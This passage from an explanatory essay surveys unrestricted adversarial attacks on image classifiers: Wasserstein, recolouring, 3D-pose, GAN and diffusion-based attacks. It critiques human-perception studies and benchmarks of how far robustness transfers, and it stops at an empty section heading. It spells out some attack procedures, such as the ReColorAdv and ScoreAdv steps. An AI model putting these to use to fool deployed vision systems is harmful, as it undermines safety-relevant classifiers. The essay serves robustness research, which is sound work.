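With a budget of 0.1, this attack cut a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. But the approximation made the attack much weaker than the budget allowed. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) tested the approximation on two random lists of numbers 0.797 apart. Projecting one to within a budget of 0.5 of the other should leave them 0.5 apart, but the approximation left them 0.27 to 0.44 apart, depending on its settings. When an attack takes small steps, the approximation therefore pulls the picture back towards the original after each step, and the attack makes little progress.

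Wu and colleagues worked out how to compute the projection exactly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of only 0.005, their attack cut accuracy to 3.4%. The approximate version left it at 65.6% with the best settings they could get to work, and at 85.7% with Wong and colleagues' settings. The exact attack needed about a twentieth of the original budget to do the same damage, so the earlier figures had greatly overstated how well networks withstand small movements of brightness.

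The correction also affects the claim that these attacks are interpretable. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their changes traced shapes in the picture, such as the strokes of a digit, whereas L-infinity changes also covered the background. They described this structure as "reflecting the actual image itself". Wu and colleagues attribute it to the entropy term. Their own attacks, which used little or no entropy, moved only a few pixels and showed no such shapes. When they gradually raised the entropy term in one of these attacks, the shapes came back. The shapes that looked meaningful to people were therefore largely a product of the approximation and were hardly needed to make the network fail.

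The original budget also ignores how bright pictures are overall, because it compares them only after scaling each one's total brightness to 1. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divided every pixel value in the MNIST test digits by 30, which the budget counts as no change. A model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their own attack then misclassified 86% of the digits. People might also have trouble reading the dimmed digits, whose white strokes are fewer than nine brightness steps above black, but a sensible budget shouldn't treat them as identical to the originals. To fix this, Hu and colleagues require the total brightness to stay the same.

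They found a related problem with clipping. If the attack moves enough brightness into a pixel to push its value above 1, clipping discards the excess, which can take the picture outside the budget. When attacks stronger than the original were clipped this way, they exceeded the budget by 50% on average. Wu and colleagues avoid this with a final adjustment that keeps the picture within both the pixel range and the budget, and their 3.4% result includes that adjustment.

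A small transport budget also makes robustness harder to prove. Many proofs give each pixel value a range and track the ranges through the network. Wong and colleagues point out that even a small budget allows any one pixel to be emptied into its neighbours or filled from them. Each pixel's range must therefore run from its minimum to its maximum, and the proof no longer guarantees anything.

A failure caused by a Wasserstein attack is about as hard to describe as one caused by a warp. The description "half a per cent of the brightness moved by one pixel" gives the size of the change, but not which pixels lost brightness or where it went.

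### One rule for each colour

Recolouring attacks change the colours of pixels without moving them. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) use a single function f to replace each colour c with f(c). Pixels of the same colour all change in the same way, so a uniformly red door becomes a slightly different uniform red. An L-infinity attack may change two identical red pixels in opposite directions, which looks like noise. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people tolerate larger changes from recolouring because the outlines and shading survive.

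Their attack, ReColorAdv, sets f as follows:

1. Lay a three-dimensional grid over the space of colours, and give each grid point its own new colour.
2. For a colour between grid points, average the changes at the eight corners of the surrounding cube, with more weight on the nearer corners.
3. Cap how far a colour may move along each of the three axes.
4. Add a penalty when neighbouring grid points move in different directions, so that similar colours change in similar ways.

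The penalty works like the one for warps, but applies to neighbouring colours instead of neighbouring pixels. The attack searches using PGD with the C&W loss. It cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%.

The choice of colour space also affects how natural the altered image looks. Equal distances in the usual red, green and blue values don't look equally large to people, and in one example an attack using those values left bright green blotches. Laidlaw and Feizi got more natural results with CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness from hue and in which distance roughly matches the difference people see.

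An attacker can also combine a colour function with an ordinary norm budget to produce pictures that neither allows alone. Suppose an attacker may brighten the whole picture by up to 10% and then move each value by up to 0.03. Two grey pixels at 0.5 can both rise to 0.55 and then move to 0.58 and 0.52. The norm budget alone wouldn't allow 0.58, and brightening alone would keep the two pixels equal. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining the two changes makes new pictures possible for any greyscale original that isn't too dark, as long as the brightening can exceed the norm budget. A model tested separately against each kind of change may therefore still fail when an attacker uses both.

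Whether a person can describe such a failure depends on how simple f is. "The reds became slightly more orange" might be enough, and anyone could test that description by changing only the reds. But a grid with ten points along each axis has 1,000 points and 3,000 numbers, almost as many as the values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and f may push reds, greens and greys in different directions. The description also leaves out the object, because f changes a given shade of red the same way in a car as in a sunset.

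*ColorFool* (2019) instead recolours meaningful regions of a scene, guided by assumptions about how people perceive colour. These changes are probably easier to describe, because a person can name a region and its new colour. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) searches for colours using a neural network that colourises photographs.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

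In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D models and graphics software to turn the object itself, which can bring a different side into view, unlike rotating a photograph. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 most realistic, 20 of them vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights. For each picture, the attacker sets six numbers, three for the object's position and three for its rotation (yaw, pitch and roll). Any rotation is allowed, but the object's centre has to stay in the frame and within a set range of depths. The background was plain grey so that the network couldn't use the scenery as a clue.

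They first checked that the network could recognise the computer-made objects. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled 83% of the ordinary upright views (36 per object), compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs. When they then drew poses at random, the network was right in 3.09% of them for the median object. Lighting made little difference, as the median object's accuracy varied by only 2.3 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes.

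The random poses varied distance as well as orientation, so the fall from 83% to 3% is not due to orientation alone. The correct answers were mostly for objects near the camera. Some of the errors must come from objects that were small in the picture, and a person might have missed some of those too. Small turns give clearer evidence of the effect of orientation. Starting from a pose that the network got right, a turn of as little as 10° in yaw, 8° in pitch or 9° in roll could produce an error.

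Alcorn and colleagues also stress that the poses that fooled Inception-v3 carry over to other networks, with 99.4% of them also fooling ResNet-50. But if ResNet-50 also misclassifies about 97% of random poses, nearly all of these poses would fool it anyway. The 75.5% that also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different data, may be more informative, though that figure also needs to be compared with YOLOv3's error rate on random poses.

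Pose failures are the easiest to state. "The network doesn't recognise a school bus lying on its side" contains no pixel values, and anyone can test it on another bus or a real photograph. Alcorn and colleagues worked in the other direction, finding photographs on the internet of objects in odd poses that the network got wrong, then reproducing the poses with their 3D models.

There is also some evidence that such statements extend to new objects, as the predictive sense of "interpretable" requires. The network was wrong about all 15 four-wheeled vehicles in 83% of the sampled poses. Its accuracy was so low that many such poses would occur by chance. If it were right about each vehicle in a random 3% of poses, independently of the others, it would be wrong about all 15 in about 62% of poses. The higher observed figure suggests that the same poses are difficult across vehicles. The network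 also did far better on ball-shaped objects, which the researchers tested separately. The explanation predicts this, because a ball looks much the same from every side.

These statements let a reader predict that the network will be wrong, but give little idea of which wrong label it will produce. Across the 30 objects, the network produced 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Even counting only answers to which the network gave a probability of at least 0.7, the median object received 240 different wrong labels. The labels weren't entirely random, since for the median object the lists of the 50 most common answers under the three kinds of lighting overlapped by 47%.

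## How do attacks built on image generators work, and do people notice them?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called latent variables, into a picture. A generator trained on handwritten digits should produce a plausible digit from almost any values of these variables, and a small change to the values might slant the digit or thicken its strokes. The attacker searches the latent variables for a picture that people assign to one class and the target classifier assigns to another. Rotation and recolouring attacks alter an existing photograph, but a generator can produce a new picture, so the attacker may have no original to stay close to.

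### Searching the latent variables

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, ran this search with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network mistakes for real ones. Their generator also takes a class label, so they could make it generate a 3, for example. A classifier trained alongside the generator predicts the class of each picture.

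To get a 3 that the attacked model reads as an 8, they start from random latent variables and minimise

−log f(8) + λ₁ × drift − λ₂ × log c(3)

Here f(8) is the probability the attacked model gives to "8", c(3) is the probability the companion classifier gives to "3", and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The drift term grows once a latent variable moves more than a small distance from its random start. Without it, the search might end at the same 3 every time. The last term substitutes for a human judge. Song and colleagues hoped that the two classifiers would make largely unrelated errors, so that a digit the companion classifies as a 3 would probably still be a 3.

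Five online workers then labelled each picture or rejected it as illegible, and the majority vote decided the result. For attacks on two models with certificates for L-infinity changes of up to 0.1, the workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of the pictures. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. All of these pictures had already fooled the model, so the percentages measure how often people still saw the intended digit, not how often the search succeeded. The certificates remain valid because a newly generated digit need not lie within 0.1 of any digit they cover.

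Workers shown a generated digit beside a real MNIST digit picked out the generated one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out PGD examples more often than generated digits (92.9% and 87.6%), after the researchers had raised PGD's budget until it succeeded about as often as the generator-based attack.

### A contest without a distance limit

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a public contest in which the attacker could submit any picture at all. Its main rules were:

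- Defenders submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. It must correctly classify 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so it can't abstain on everything.
- Attackers have full access to the model.
- At least three people judge each submitted picture. The attack succeeds only if they all agree on the class and the model confidently gives the other answer.
- The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize pool.

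Without a norm ball, a submitted picture has no label until people judge it, so whether an attack succeeds depends on their decision and on how their votes are combined. If three out of five people call a picture a 7, Song and colleagues' majority rule labels it a 7, but the contest, which requires unanimity, would discard it. This stricter rule helps the defender, but it also excludes pictures that a reasonable person might label as the model did.

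The judges also had to confirm that the bird or bicycle was complete, unobstructed and not a toy or a painting. They did not have to say whether anyone had edited the picture, and the rules allowed photorealistic computer renderings.

The full contest seems never to have opened. It began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two with norm limits and one using rotations and shifts. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three, counting only the 80% of pictures on which it did not abstain. The organisers say on the contest's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, that they are checking this result and preparing the next phase. That note dates from April 2020, according to a copy at Ecosyste.ms, and the code last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing.

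### Natural colours and borrowed textures

Other attacks use a trained network to edit an existing photograph. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Anand Bhattad and colleagues use a network that colours greyscale photographs. Its inputs are the brightness of every pixel, some hints (small patches of colour) and a mask marking where the hints go. The attacker leaves the brightness unchanged and adjusts the hints and mask using gradients until the classifier gives the target label. The network tends to keep colours smooth within each object.

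To avoid colouring roads blue, the attack sorts the photograph's colours into eight clusters and takes 50 true-colour hints from the four clusters where the network's colour predictions are most certain. It therefore mostly recolours objects like umbrellas, which can be any colour, rather than roads, which are nearly always grey.

Another version of the attack altered the colouring network's own parameters and used no hints. The colours looked unnatural but were easier to interpret. Pictures aimed at "golf cart" took on a green tint, like the grass in most photographs of golf carts, and a grey road turned blue when the target was a tench, a fish. With hints, the pictures looked more natural, but the link between colour and target was weaker, which in this case made the cause of the error harder to recognise.

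Their second attack changes a photograph's texture to resemble that of a picture from the target class. They choose the target picture whose features are closest to the photograph's. The attack measures how strongly pairs of feature detectors in a network respond together, regardless of where in the picture they respond, and adjusts the photograph until these statistics approach the target picture's. The objective does not preserve the photograph's content, so they limit the damage by stopping after a few steps, 14 in the main version.

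For both attacks, 598 online workers saw an attacked and an unaltered picture for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the attacked picture up to 47.6% of the time for colour and 43.3% for texture. With at least 6,000 judgements per attack, the texture result is clearly below the 50% expected by chance. Workers chose pictures from a pixel attack only 33% of the time when its largest change was 0.35. The recoloured pictures had a larger maximum change, averaging above 0.42.

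Bhattad and colleagues conclude that the changes are "imperceptible", which this test can't show. The workers apparently often compared two different photographs, because 200 originals and 200 attacked versions yielded 600 pairs. The subject of the photograph clearly influenced their choices. Even with the faint changes of the C&W attack, they picked the attacked picture 68% of the time for mergansers (a kind of duck) and 39% for photocopiers. Workers can easily pick a recoloured umbrella over a different photograph, though anyone who saw it beside the original would notice the new colour.

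### Steering a diffusion model

Most of the newer attacks use a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the noise added to photographs. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts.

In classifier guidance, which *Generative Models* (2026) describes, each of these steps also moves the picture along a gradient that raises a classifier's probability for a chosen label, such as "goldfish". An attacker can ask the diffusion model for a dog while taking the "goldfish" gradient from the model under attack. But people use the same method to generate ordinary pictures of goldfish, and against a perfect classifier the gradient could succeed only by producing an actual picture of a goldfish. The attacker therefore also needs a way to keep the picture recognizable as a dog.

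One approach starts with a real photograph and runs the generation process backwards to find the noise from which the diffusion model would rebuild it, as in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025). *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which attacks the distance images made by laser scanners, starts steering the image toward an adversarial result only after the early steps have fixed the layout of the scene. AdvDiffuser (2023) alters the predicted clean picture at each step but uses a class activation map to spare the most salient areas. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), AdvDiffuser fooled leading RobustBench models nearly every time.

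Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, combine several of these ideas. Each denoising step has three parts:

1. Predict the noise twice, with the true label and without a label, and exaggerate the difference: (1 + s) × the first prediction − s × the second. Removing this noise gives a picture x that is more typical of the true class.
2. Push the picture towards the target label: new x = x + σ² × a × gradient of log p(target | x). Here p is the attacked model's probability, σ is the noise level of the step and a sets the strength of the push.
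3. If there is a reference photograph, add the same level of noise to it and blend it in: m × reference + (1 − m) × x. The saliency map m is close to 1 where the attacked model relies most on the photograph.

After a full run, the attack shifts the starting noise slightly towards the target and runs again. It keeps any picture that the model labels as the target.

Huang and Tang describe both the steering and the saliency map as interpretable. But ScoreAdv restores the reference photograph in the area the map highlights, so most of the attack's changes remain in the rest of the picture. It would probably do badly on the score used to evaluate StrAttack. A person can read the map, but it doesn't explain why the finished picture fools the model.

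On ImageNet, ScoreAdv fooled the ResNet-50 it attacked 97.6% of the time, and its pictures fooled nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average. AdvDiffuser averaged 45.6% on those nine, and PGD 23.8%. Success is judged by comparing a network's answer with the label given to the generator, which is assumed to be the picture's true class. Song and colleagues also gave their generator a label, and their workers rejected that label for more than a tenth of the digits made to attack the certified models. Fooling other networks doesn't show that a picture still matches its label, because those networks would also change their answers if the picture had begun to show something else.

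*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes an attacker who sees only the model's scores and may ask for few of them at each step. Some of the steering therefore comes from the diffusion model itself:

direction = −(noise predicted for the target label − noise predicted without a label) / noise level

By Bayes' rule, this points roughly towards pictures more typical of the target class. The attacker needs no gradient from the victim, but now adds features that the generator associates with real examples of the target. These features could make the error easier for a person to recognise, but they also make it more important to check that the picture still belongs to its true class.

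### Do people notice?

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six unrestricted attacks on the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs, against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They recruited participants online and required them to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. The 346 people whose data they kept each rated 50 real and 50 attacked pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), giving 34,600 ratings. Each participant saw attacked pictures from only one attack and completed six attention checks.

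The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate every picture on the same scale. The last column shows how often GPT-4o gave an attacked picture a negative rating.

| Attack | What it changes | Fooled the model | People's rating, attacked | People's rating, real | GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% |
| cAdv (Bhattad and colleagues) | Colours, through a colouring network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% |
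| Natural Color Fool | Colours of regions, from a library of realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion latents, with limits on structure | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion samples that stay close in meaning to the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% |
| ACA | Diffusion latents found from the original | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if its images' average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real images. They used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two groups are the same. None of the six attacks passed. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove a difference, but the gaps in average rating ranged from 1.1 points for AdvPP to 2.7 for Natural Color Fool.

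GPT-4o consistently flagged the pictures from four attacks, missed many of ACA's and classified most of AdvPP's as real. Standard measures of image quality were a much worse substitute for human judgment than GPT-4o. A combination of eight of them ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found its pictures the most obviously modified. Several earlier attack papers, including those on DiffAttack and ACA, relied on automated measures alone.

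The two most noticed colour-based attacks left strong tints or patches of colour. DiffAttack often smoothed textures and damaged written text, while AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's pictures as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

They conclude that an attack's success against the model does not correlate with how hard it is to notice. But in their table, the attack that fooled the model most often was the easiest to notice, and the one that fooled it least often was the hardest. This suggests a trade-off, though six attacks are too few to establish one. AdvPP's rating also comes from only the 240 or so pictures on which it succeeded, and those may have needed the smallest changes.

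cAdv did far worse here than in its makers' own study, where workers chose its pictures almost half the time. SCOOTER's participants had just practised spotting edits, and they spent about ten seconds on each picture instead of three. The attacked model was different as well. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, and Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that a robust model may force an attack to make more obvious changes. They looked into this by testing the same pictures on four ordinary networks, and found almost no relation between how many of them a picture fooled and how well it passed as real. But those pictures were still made to fool the robust model. Pictures made against an ordinary network might be harder to notice, so the result applies most directly to attacks on robust models.

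### Three standards of success

Papers on unrestricted attacks mix three different claims: that people can't see the change, that the picture looks real, and that its true class is the same. If people can't see the change, the other two usually follow, at least when the original looks real. But neither of those two implies the other claims. If an attack turns a red car blue, the picture can still look real, but anyone who knows the original was red can see the change. A generated cat can look real when the attacker asked for a dog, and a badly tinted lizard is still a lizard even if the picture doesn't look real.

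*Natural Color Fool* (2022) says that unrestricted attacks usually modify a picture significantly but can still be "human-imperceptible". This may mean that the result looks natural, which is a different standard from the change being unnoticeable. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2025) describes CRAFTed-Diffusion, an image generator retrained to produce pictures that a classifier gets wrong. The paper calls these pictures "perceptually indistinguishable" from normal ones, based on the researchers' own visual inspection.

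| Attack | What its makers claim | How anyone checked |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search (Song and colleagues) | True class unchanged | Five workers voted on the class; others tried to spot the generated digit |
| Colour and texture (Bhattad and colleagues) | Looks real; change cannot be seen | Workers chose the more realistic picture; SCOOTER asked whether the recoloured ones looked modified |
| Natural Color Fool | Change cannot be seen | SCOOTER asked whether the picture looked modified |
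| DiffAttack | Change cannot be seen | Automated measures; SCOOTER asked whether the picture looked modified |
| ScoreAdv | Looks natural; true class unchanged | The success rate takes the class from the generator's label |
| CRAFTed-Diffusion | Cannot be told from normal output | The researchers inspected the pictures themselves |

SCOOTER's question falls between the first two standards. Participants didn't see the original, so an attack could pass by replacing a red car with a convincing blue one. An attack that fails has certainly made a visible change, and has also made the picture look less genuine than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as one that keeps its class, but their participants never named the object in the picture. This may hardly matter for the tinted pictures, but it matters more for ACA, whose pictures often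 show the main object in an abstract form.

### Can a visible change still be a valid failure?

An attacker doesn't always need to hide the change, so someone defending the use of these attacks can reasonably ask why SCOOTER's result matters. Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces a stop sign with one designed to fool a car. The font and size may differ, as long as drivers still see a stop sign. Borji's definition and the rules of the 2018 contest would both accept a picture of such a sign.

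This reply is right about what counts as a failure. If a network calls a strangely tinted lizard something else, and everyone who sees the picture still calls it a lizard, the network is wrong. But accepting the reply means dropping the claim, made in many of these papers, that the change is imperceptible. The reply also depends entirely on people still recognizing the true class, which most of the newer tests don't check. Researchers could check this fairly easily, because Fazlija and colleagues have published their attacked pictures. New participants would only have to name the main object, with "unclear" as one of the answers.

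A visible change is an advantage for interpretability, because people can hardly recognise what caused a failure if they can't see the change without enlarging it. The green tint on the golf-cart pictures would probably fail SCOOTER's test by a wide margin, but it gives a specific explanation for the model's error that anyone could test by tinting other photographs green.

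## Do models hardened against norm-bounded attacks resist structured ones?

If training against norm-bounded attacks also protected a model against warps, tints and snow, a norm-based test would be a good substitute for testing each of them, because structured attacks would reveal few failures that it misses. Researchers check whether protection transfers in this way by training a model against one kind of attack and testing it against kinds not used in training.

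To measure how well norm-bounded training protects against a structured attack, researchers need to compare the norm-trained model with two others. An ordinary model shows how much damage the attack does when there is no defence, and a model trained directly against the attack shows roughly how much training could achieve. The norm-trained model usually falls somewhere between the two. The result also depends on the attack's strength, since almost any model can still classify an image warped by a tenth of a pixel, but no model can classify one scrambled beyond recognition.

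### A higher norm score and a worse model

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adversarially trained 48 models, mostly on 100 of the ImageNet classes, and tested them with eight attacks. For each attack they ran six strengths and calculated

score = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack)

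A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as one trained against that attack. The attack strengths range from one that barely affects a model trained against it to one that cuts that model's accuracy below 25% or confuses people. This range matters because one of their models, trained with a large L2 budget, seemed to resist small warps, but strong warps showed that its robustness had not transferred.

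The "unforeseen" score averages results for six attacks: L1, warping, fog, snow, Gabor noise (a striped texture laid over the picture) and JPEG, which alters the frequency values that a JPEG file stores. L1 is a norm, so only five of the six attacks are structured. The budgets in the table are on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | L-infinity score | L2 score | Unforeseen score |
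|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training against norm-bounded attacks also helps against unforeseen attacks, on which every norm-trained model in the table scores at least twice as high as the ordinary one. But raising the L-infinity training budget from 4 to 32 improves the L-infinity score by 16 points and lowers the unforeseen score by more than 10. Choosing between these two models by L-infinity score would therefore select the one that does worse on everything else in the table, including unaltered pictures.

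The L2 score also falls, from 73.6 to 41.9, which is a larger loss than on structured attacks. The model therefore seems to have specialised in one kind of change at the expense of all the others.

### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Training against several attacks at once can't always make a model robust to all of them. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that, in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one kind of change implies vulnerability to another.

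Suppose each picture has one strong feature, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and 10,000 weak features, which average +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs but vary a lot individually. The variation cancels out when a model adds up the weak features, so either source of information is enough to tell the two animals apart. Now consider two attackers:

- The L-infinity attacker may change each feature by 0.1, and lowers all of them on a cat. The weak features now average −0.05, exactly as they would for a dog, and the strong feature is still 0.9.
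- The L1 attacker may make changes that add up to 1.9, and spends all of it on a dog's strong feature, raising it from −1 to 0.9. The weak features still average −0.05.

The altered cat and the altered dog are identical inputs, so no model can label both correctly. A model that relies on the strong feature withstands the L-infinity attacker but not the L1 attacker, while a model that relies on the weak features withstands only the L1 attacker. Tramèr and Boneh prove a conflict of this kind between L-infinity and L1 changes, and another between L-infinity changes and rotations with shifts, which matters most for structured attacks.

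Real photographs may not behave like this example, and the experiments are harder to interpret than the proofs. When Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST model against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together, it reached only 50% accuracy under attack. They attribute part of the drop in accuracy to gradient masking, in which a model learns misleading gradients, so the attack used in training misses harmful changes that still exist. That part of the drop comes from the training method, and a better method might avoid it.

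*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* also tests attackers who combine two kinds of change, for instance half of the permitted rotation and half of the permitted L-infinity noise. In the conference slides, accuracy appears to be 96% with no attack, 70% against one kind of change, 65% when the attacker can choose between two kinds, and 55% when the attacker can mix them. The last drop matters most to anyone who tests attacks one at a time, because the mixture uses only half of each budget and still lowers accuracy more than either attack does at full strength.

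Even these figures may be too high. Maini, Wong and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks. Running PGD from several random starting points and keeping the worst result usually finds more errors.

### Eight attacks that no defence may train on

By 2023 the unforeseen-attack test had grown into a larger benchmark, ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a revision that keeps the title and date of the first version, describe nineteen attacks outside the Lp norms, eighteen of them new. Eight form the core of the test, and a defence may not use any of those eight in training:

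- Wood lays a pattern of rings over the picture.
- Glitch greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons.
- Pixel merges blocks of pixels, as in a low-quality image.
- Elastic is a smoothed version of the warping attack by Xiao and colleagues.
- Snow, Gabor and JPEG continue from the earlier benchmark in altered form.

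Each attack uses a formula to turn the original picture and a list of settings into an altered picture, and PGD searches for the settings that do the most harm. The attacks still have an L-infinity or L2 limit, but it applies to settings such as the brightness of snowflakes, not to the change in each pixel.

The method used to choose the attack's settings accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 55.2% of pictures correctly with random settings and 1.6% with settings chosen by PGD. In a separate comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient search cut it to 7.2%. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues had found that random search lowered accuracy more than gradient search did.

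The summary score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. Unlike the 2019 score, it isn't divided by the accuracy of purpose-trained models, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap training could close.

Kaufmann and colleagues also checked that attacked pictures keep their class. Four people labelled each picture from a list of options, and the majority chose the correct label for 95.4% of unaltered pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. For the Glitch attack, the figure was only 80.2%. Raters called 16% of the Glitch pictures corrupted or ambiguous, so it is unclear whether some of the models' errors on them are really errors.

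The table gives accuracies in per cent. The L-infinity column uses PGD with the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

| Model | Unaltered | L-infinity | UA2 | JPEG | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity trained (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 trained (5) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
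| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity trained (4/255) | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 46.2 |

Among adversarially trained models, those with higher norm robustness also tend to have higher UA2, but across all models L-infinity accuracy predicts UA2 poorly. The normally trained ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack but almost twice the UA2 of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. These two networks also differ in design, size and training data. The two ResNet-50s in the first two rows are a cleaner comparison. Between them, L-infinity training raises accuracy under all eight attacks, but very unevenly. Accuracy rises from 6.3% to 23.9% under Wood, but only from 0.9% to 1.2% under Gabor.

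Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because a ResNet-50 trained this way has a UA2 of 13.9, against 10.0 for L-infinity training. But this advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, L2 training averages 10.2 and L-infinity training 10.4. On CIFAR-10 with a very large set of generated training images, L-infinity training was slightly ahead, at 51.5 against 51.2. The 2019 results favoured L2 more clearly, though their six attacks also included JPEG. I would not put much weight on the choice of norm.

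DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the best score in the table. Its 15.3% accuracy under the L-infinity attack is doubtful, because it fell to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with the stronger AutoAttack. The accuracy of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight core attacks also search with PGD, so a better search might lower DINOv2's UA2 as well. The benchmark may therefore overstate the robustness of ordinary models relative to adversarially trained ones.

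Even so, testing a model against a norm-bounded attack can't replace testing it against the others. The L-infinity-trained ConvNeXt withstands the norm-bounded attack on 58.0% of pictures but Kaleidoscope on only 2.5%, although people had no more trouble with Kaleidoscope's polygons than with most of the other attacks.

### Measuring distance inside a network

Training against every possible structured attack is impossible, but a single budget might cover many of them if it measured what people see. LPIPS, the learned distance introduced in the first section, is the best-known candidate. Each layer of its network has a grid of positions, with a list of activations (the numbers that the layer produces) at each one. For two pictures, the calculation has four steps:

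1. At every position, scale the list of activations so that its L2 norm is 1.
2. Divide the result by √(width × height) of the layer's grid, so that layers with many positions don't dominate.
3. Join the numbers from all layers into one long list, φ(x).
4. Take the L2 distance between the two lists.

In symbols,

LPIPS(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Suppose two pictures' activations differ only at a quarter of the positions in one layer, where the scaled lists of activations are a distance of 1 apart. The LPIPS distance is then √(¼ × 1²) = 0.5. So LPIPS is still an L2 norm, but of a change in activations. The original version also weights the activations to fit human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, omits the weights because the unweighted version already follows human judgements well.

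The case for a single budget rests on a comparison of how far L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks moved the picture. The LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that people found about equally noticeable. The Lp distances varied enormously between types, so an Lp ball large enough to hold all of the attacks would be far too large to train on.

The 0.94 correlation between LPIPS and human judgements is based on 21 averages, one for each of seven attacks at each of three strengths. It shows that LPIPS ranks kinds of attack well, but LPIPS could still be inaccurate for many individual pictures.

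Staying inside an LPIPS budget is harder than clipping pixels. The main attack, called LPA, therefore replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

misclassification loss − λ × max(0, LPIPS(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero while the altered picture x′ is within the budget ε, and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an error within the budget.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with this attack in place of PGD. To save time, the training version of the attack doesn't search for the best λ or force the result back inside the budget. The network used to measure LPIPS can be a separate one, such as AlexNet (an early ImageNet classifier), or the network being trained, in which case the measure changes during training.

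### What perceptual training gains and costs

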